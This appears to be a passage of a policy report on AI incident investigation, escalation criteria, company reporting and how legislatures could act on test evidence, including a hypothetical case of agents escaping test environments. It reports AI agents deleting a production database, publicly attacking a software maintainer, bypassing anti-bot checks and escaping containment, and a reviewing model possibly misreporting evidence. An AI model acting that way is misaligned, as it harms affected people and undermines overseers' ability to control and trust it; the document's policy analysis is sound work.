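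Legal powers would not solve every problem. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, so the investigators had to use AI agents to read most of them. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. It made mistakes, including overlooking a large amount of data, and sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably. The investigators did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

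### What an incident file should contain

Investigators also need someone to have kept records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out which records to keep, drawing on methods for investigating human error in fields such as aviation. It sorts the causes of incidents into three groups: how developers built the agent, the conditions the agent worked in, and mistakes the agent made in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. One incident can have causes from all three groups.

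| Kind of record | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A version without personal data | Complete inputs, outputs and reasoning, with times |
| The system | Exact model and version, with links to public documents | Training details, a log of changes and, for severe cases, access to the model |
| Tools | What each tool is and what it lets the agent do | What the agent tried to do with the tool, and any errors |

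In the PocketOS case, for instance, the logs could show why the agent decided to delete the database, and the tool records would show the gaps in Railway's safeguards. Both would matter, because a better model would have left those gaps open, and the gaps alone don't explain the agent's decision.

Companies often delete such records. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept users' conversations for 30 days by default, and both it and OpenAI let approved customers have nothing stored. There are good privacy reasons for this, so the paper suggests keeping logs for longer when an agent does riskier work, such as handling money. The investigation at OpenAI showed that developers also need to store logs where agents cannot change them, which the 2025 paper did not address. An agent's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because it does not always reflect how the model reached its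 decision.

### Deciding which incidents matter

Someone then has to decide which reports need an urgent response. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs international coordination. Assessors check whether AI helped cause the event, whether the law excludes that type of case, and how severe, widespread and reversible the harm is. They also check whether the event was a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere. A few events, including theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control, go straight to the top level even if no harm has followed. Related incidents count together, so many small harms with one cause can add up to a serious incident.

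Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five qualified for escalation, including a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude. Two led to a lower-level alert, and both involved agents. In one, researchers took under three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for agents. The database held 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The procedure discarded the remaining three, including an alleged poison plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

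The test shows that people can apply the criteria, but it is weak evidence that the criteria give the right answers. The researchers wrote the criteria and judged the cases themselves, with no independent list of correct results for comparison. Some results needed generous interpretation, since two of the five escalated cases, sexual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots, did not reach the required severity in any single category of harm. None of the ten cases was a break-in from the summer of 2026, although the attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified as a loss of control.

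### Will companies report, and will anyone listen?

Developers usually see the first signs of danger but have the least reason to reveal them. Even mandatory reporting systems miss many incidents, and Bommasani and colleagues cite low compliance with rules on reporting reactions to vaccines. They recommend mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users. California's system already accepts reports from the public. Outsiders can sometimes find incidents without a company's help. In October, Transluce's *Incident Investigations* described how several companies' models had tried to get past registration and anti-bot checks on websites during tests, but in another case Transluce could not identify the model or its operator.

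Fear of lawsuits is harder to deal with in AI than in aviation. According to a NASA filing, the reports the agency collects come from individuals, not businesses. Forgiving a pilot's honest mistake does the public little harm, but forgiving a large developer could remove its reason to be careful. Anonymity would also give developers little protection, because there are so few that competitors could often guess who filed a report. A reasonable compromise would keep the report itself out of court, as the law does with NTSB reports, but leave the company liable for what it did. Individual employees could have stronger protection.

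An agency with enough staff can handle large numbers of minor reports. In February 2026, NASA's system received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports. Interpreting the totals would be harder. Suppose users file 50 reports about an agent that has completed ten million tasks and five about an agent that has completed 100,000. The first has five reports per million tasks and the second has 50. Gailmard and colleagues therefore want regulators to have each system's usage figures, which developers rarely publish.

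People can also get used to small failures. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Engineers had found damage to the space shuttle's rubber seals after earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage easier to accept. Aviation's reporting systems have not solved the problem. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found that planes and helicopters had come close to each other around the airport more than 15,000 times in just over three years. The FAA had the data but had not acted on the pattern.

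The same could happen with AI agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. If escapes become routine and do little damage, each new one will attract less attention. Gomez and colleagues suggest a remedy from banking, where firms decide in advance how much fraud loss they will tolerate and escalate when losses exceed that limit. They caution that too few AI incidents have been recorded so far to establish a normal rate. This makes it hard to apply the remedy to common, minor errors, but a regulator does not need to know the normal rate to require an investigation of every break-in at an outside organisation.

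## Which institutions would make advance evidence usable to legislators?

Test results and incident reports change a law only if legislators hear about them, believe them and can act on them. Researchers have studied when this happens by giving evidence to randomly chosen politicians and comparing them with colleagues who did not receive it.

### How politicians respond to evidence

At a 2016 convention in Brasília, researchers invited the mayors of 881 municipalities, chosen at random from 1,818, to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. Earlier trials had found that such letters lead more people to pay. About 38% of the invited mayors came. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) found that attending made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to be sending the letters 15 to 24 months later. In the comparison group, 32% sent them. Across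 all invited mayors, including those who didn't attend, the increase was about four points.

In a separate experiment, 764 Brazilian officials could spend part of an experimental budget to learn what a study of programmes for young children had found. They offered about $36 on average, and more for large studies than for small ones. After seeing the result, officials on average moved their estimates towards it, but about a quarter did not change theirs.

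The mayors had an easy decision because reminder letters are cheap and a mayor has far more freedom to act alone than a legislator does. The researchers also had the backing of an association that the mayors trusted. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation from the same people might have worked just as well without evidence.

In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) tested briefings in an American state legislature. A staff member of its veterans' caucus met 76 legislators one at a time and briefed each on four bills chosen at random from 16. The legislators received a short summary of the problem, the current law and the cost. They cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had discussed and 8.1% of the others. One bill contained a serious drafting error, and legislators briefed on it were about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for it. This result comes from only one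 bill, but it suggests that the briefings informed legislators as well as promoting the bills.

Veterans' bills are also an unusually favourable subject for briefings. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, whereas AI companies lobby heavily. The briefings had little effect on legislators who rarely supported the sponsor's other bills. Zelizer therefore concludes in the journal version, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), that the information increased polarisation as well as support.

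*Motivated reasoning and policy information* cites several studies in which elected politicians interpreted evidence to suit their existing beliefs. In one, researchers gave 954 Danish city councillors invented figures on public satisfaction with two suppliers of a service, such as two schools. The councillors had to work out from raw numbers that one supplier satisfied 84% of people and the other 75%. When the suppliers were labelled A and B, about three-quarters of the councillors chose the better one. When the labels were "public" and "private", 84% to 98% of those whose views the figures supported chose correctly, compared with only 38% to 61% of those whose views the figures most contradicted.

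More evidence did not narrow the gap between the two camps. Some councillors received five sets of figures instead of one, all pointing the same way. When the figures favoured the private supplier, the gap grew from 28 to 50 points, mainly because councillors who liked that answer identified it correctly more often. The gap also grew when the figures favoured the public supplier, but that increase could have been due to chance.

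### What usable evidence needs

These experiments suggest that evidence should reach legislators before they decide, since the warning about the faulty bill was useful only because the vote had not yet happened. The evidence should also be comparable across companies, because a legislator who has to convert one company's figures into another's has more chances to make mistakes and can more easily reach the answer they prefer.

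Legislators must also trust the source. In four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, a nonpartisan staff member influenced legislators more than a public advocate or professional lobbyists did. Finally, evidence must be linked to a decision. The Brazilian mayors could send a letter and the American legislators could sign a bill, but a senator who hears that an agent escaped from a test in three of 60 runs may have no similar step to take.

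No experiment has varied all four of these things, and none of the experiments concerned AI. They are still a reasonable basis for judging existing and proposed institutions.

### Advice inside the legislature

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because members did not want to depend on the executive branch and companies for technical advice. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its board. Committees asked for studies, and the board decided which to approve. For each study, the staff consulted a panel of outside experts and interested groups, then set out the options without recommending one. The OTA produced about 750 reports and papers.

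In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use lie detectors on many more federal employees, and a House committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) whether they worked. The OTA found some evidence for using them in criminal investigations but very little for screening employees. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them for screening. The study was not the only reason for the law, but it gave Congress an answer from a source independent of both the administration and the companies selling the tests.

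Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and promised to cut Congress's own spending. In 1995 they stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which cost about $22 million a year. Critics said that its studies took too long and duplicated other agencies' work. Some conservatives had also distrusted it since 1984, when a paper it published called the chance of a near-perfect missile defence too remote to guide policy. Its board had equal numbers from both parties, but that did not protect it. The law that created the OTA is still in force, so Congress could revive it by funding it again.

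Nobody has measured what Congress lost, but the state Zelizer studied offers a rough comparison. A few years before the experiment, its legislature abolished a joint committee on veterans' affairs in a reorganisation unrelated to veterans. In the next assembly, the share of veterans' bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5% to 4.7%. Cosponsorship of other bills did not fall in the same way. Zelizer thinks legislators who knew less were more reluctant to take a position.

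Other bodies took over parts of the OTA's work. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions quickly but does not test anything. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, began assessing technologies in 2002 and set up a dedicated science team in 2019. Because the GAO has a legal right to most agency records, it could examine how CAISI, the federal AI testing body, evaluates models and tell Congress whether the work is sound. However, it has no general right to an AI company's files.

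Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, is smaller and quicker. Its board includes scientists and members of both Houses. The office is best known for briefings of a few pages, which outside experts review. These neutral briefings are close to what worked in Zelizer's experiment. But the office mostly relies on published research and interviews, so it can't tell MPs what the AI Security Institute has found and kept confidential.

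Offices of this kind are good at earning trust, and the OTA was also good at answering committees that had decisions to make. But its slow pace would be a serious problem for studying AI. A two-year study of agents that began in January 2025 would still be unfinished. A revived OTA would need to produce briefings within weeks, and some of its staff would need security clearances to read classified test results.

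### Separating the tester from the judge

Advisers inside a legislature depend on someone else to produce the evidence. Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard for dangerous hacking ability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside expert able to catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as third-party assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

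The research centres already have secure buildings and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts also restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. This gives them an advantage over auditors under the Illinois law, whom developers will choose and pay. The extra step would take time, but the Federation of American Scientists considers this manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department.

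However, the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a research centre that said the NSA had set its standard too high would be criticising its own sponsor. One safeguard would be to send the assessor's opinion to the congressional intelligence committees and the NSA at the same time. Otherwise the proposal would make the government's decisions more reliable but give legislators no new information.

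CAISI's more basic problem is finding staff. On July 22, the day after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, said the incident showed that the government's testing body needed adequate resources. Whitford (2026), in *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body*, reported that a White House official thought the team could "certainly benefit" from more resources but said that hiring was difficult. AI companies compete for the same experts and can pay them far more. Without enough staff, a testing body has to rely more on developers' own tests and explanations, which makes it less independent even if its rules are strict.

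### Shared scientific assessment

Legislators also need help with evidence that conflicts. In Stanford HAI's interview *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani described a "deluge" of papers, company reports and news articles and said policymakers need ways to combine the credible ones. Bommasani considers the *International AI Safety Report* a starting point. Yoshua Bengio led the review, which Britain commissioned after hosting an AI safety summit in 2023. Almost 100 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025, and 30 countries took part in nominating them. A second edition followed in February 2026.

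In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a body with a similar purpose, a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and are to report every year without prescribing policy. The United States opposed the appointment of its members in February 2026.

Both bodies can tell a legislator which findings most specialists accept and which they dispute, which a single company's report cannot do. But a yearly report on AI soon goes out of date, and neither body runs its own tests. The UN panel may also have trouble earning trust in Washington, where the name "United Nations" could affect some readers much as the labels "public" and "private" affected the Danish councillors.

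The link between these reports and decisions is even weaker. The Montreal Protocol tied its limits to scientific reviews, but there is no comparable treaty whose limits the UN panel's report could change. Both bodies also avoid recommending policy, which protects their neutrality, but the Warnock committee was useful because it made recommendations. A legislature could create this link itself, for example by requiring a committee to hold a hearing within 60 days of each edition and state in writing whether the law needs amending.

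### Reports that the law requires

Some laws require officials to report to the legislature on fixed dates, whether or not the subject is in the news. Under California's SB 53, starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must publish one of whistleblower reports. The state's Department of Technology must review recent evidence every year and recommend whether to update parts of the law.

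It must review only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. These determine which companies the law covers. Nobody has to advise on whether the definition of a reportable incident is too narrow, although state officials judged that the attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold. The first summary could therefore list no incidents for the year of that attack, and legislators who relied on it would not learn of an event that newspapers had reported.

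The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, the testing bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would give Congress much more evidence. The Department of Energy would have to set up a test programme within 90 days. Developers of the most advanced systems could not deploy them without taking part, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight based on the test results, and then update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

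This design meets most of the four needs. Every covered developer would go through the same programme, the first plan would arrive within a year, and the expiry date would force a vote. Trust is less certain because the department, despite its long experience of keeping nuclear secrets, also works with AI companies to speed up scientific research. The Federal Aviation Administration had a similar conflict until 1996. Congress has not passed the bill. Federal agencies must already send Congress thousands of reports, so even a good plan could go unread if no committee had to respond to it.

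### Triggers written into law

A legislature can write an if-then arrangement into law as a trigger, which brings a duty into force when a measurement reaches a threshold. American unemployment insurance has a trigger for extra weeks of benefits, so Congress does not have to vote again in each recession. A state's workers can receive the extra weeks once its insured unemployment rate is at least 5% and at least 20% above its average for the same period in the previous two years.

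The EU's AI Act applies stricter duties to models above a threshold of computing power. If a model falls below the threshold but seems dangerous, a panel of independent scientists can send the European Commission a formal alert. The Commission can then impose the stricter duties on that model without a new law.

A trigger may also reduce motivated reasoning, because legislators would agree on what a result means before they know whose model produced it. The Danish councillors similarly read the figures more accurately when the suppliers were called A and B. Nobody has tested this with a real law, and legislators may still take sides if they expect a particular company to reach the threshold first.

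The harder problem is choosing what to measure. Computing power is easy to count but is only a rough guide to what a model can do. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure called perplexity. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. For a text of *N* tokens, in which the model gave the actual tokens the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*N*</sub>, the calculation is:

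log-perplexity = −(log *p*<sub>1</sub> + log *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + log *p*<sub>*N*</sub>) ÷ *N*

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). Better models have lower scores. Pachocki expected new abilities to emerge as log-perplexity fell to between 0.68 and 0.70, but did not know what they would be. Under the proposal, developers would commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until researchers had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

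Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, supported the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to a company that didn't. The proposal was for companies to restrain themselves, and a legislature would have to supply these details to turn it into law.

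Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but argued that it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. First, it misses much of what makes models capable because it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Second, it is easy to game. Third, it would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, since that would make a model more capable without bringing it closer to the limit. These objections are especially serious for agents, which owe much of their skill at long tasks to reinforcement learning, which perplexity leaves out.

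Companies' perplexity scores are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give the next word a probability of one quarter. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity is 4. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, so its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the word no better. A regulator could avoid this problem by measuring perplexity per character instead of per token. It would also need a text that no company had trained on. OpenAI's published scores came from its own private code, which outsiders cannot use to check them.

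Speed is another difficulty. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity in OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. Crossing the range that Pachocki singled out would have taken about 11 months at the earlier rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the recent one. An annual report could easily miss the whole transition, but a trigger would work if someone measured every new model before the company used it.

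### One path from a test to a duty

Suppose that in March 2027 a developer in California is testing a new model for internal use. In three of 60 runs, an agent escapes its test environment without harming anyone. The state's current law probably does not require the developer to report this as an incident. The table traces the result through the existing system until the legislature adds such escapes to the list of reportable incidents. The dates assume that everyone acts promptly.

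| Date | Step | What could break the path |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | The developer records the result in its assessment of catastrophic risk | Capture: the developer judges for itself whether the result matters |
| June 2027 | It sends a summary to the Office of Emergency Services | Secrecy: the summary is exempt from public records law and may leave out the details |
| Autumn 2027 | An outside assessor repeats the test | Capture: no law requires this, so the assessor needs the developer's permission |
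| January 2028 | The Department of Technology recommends a wider definition | Delay: its required review does not cover this definition |
| February to August 2028 | A committee hears the evidence, and both chambers pass an amendment | Delay and lobbying: other bills compete for time, and companies may oppose this one |
| September 2028 | The governor signs it | A veto |
| January 2029 | The duty takes effect | Delay: the company may have replaced the model long before |

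The whole process would take 22 months and could easily fail at the second step. SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. If a developer reports only that it found and fixed a containment problem, officials have no reason to ask for more. A standard form would help, and it could require the number of runs, the tools the agent had, the number of escapes and the number of transcripts that someone checked. The office could then privately show the completed form to a few committee members and their staff, without revealing how the agent got out.

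The legislature could close the gap at the fourth step even more easily by adding the incident definition to the Department of Technology's yearly review. Until it does, the evidence would reach the committee only if a legislator, a journalist or a whistleblower took an interest.

If the legislature had written a trigger into law, it would have done most of this work beforehand. The law might require a developer to report all further escapes and monitor its agents continuously once a state-appointed assessor has confirmed an escape. If the assessor confirmed the March result in April, these duties could begin in May. The threshold should be a single confirmed escape rather than a failure rate, because the developer's lawyers could dispute whether a rate had been met. Three escapes in 60 runs is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

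The trigger would also give developers a reason to run fewer tests or look less closely at the results, because finding an escape would bring extra duties. The law would therefore have to require the tests and let the assessor choose some of them. It could also end the extra duties after a year unless the assessor found another escape, so that a false alarm would lead to a year of monitoring instead of a permanent rule.
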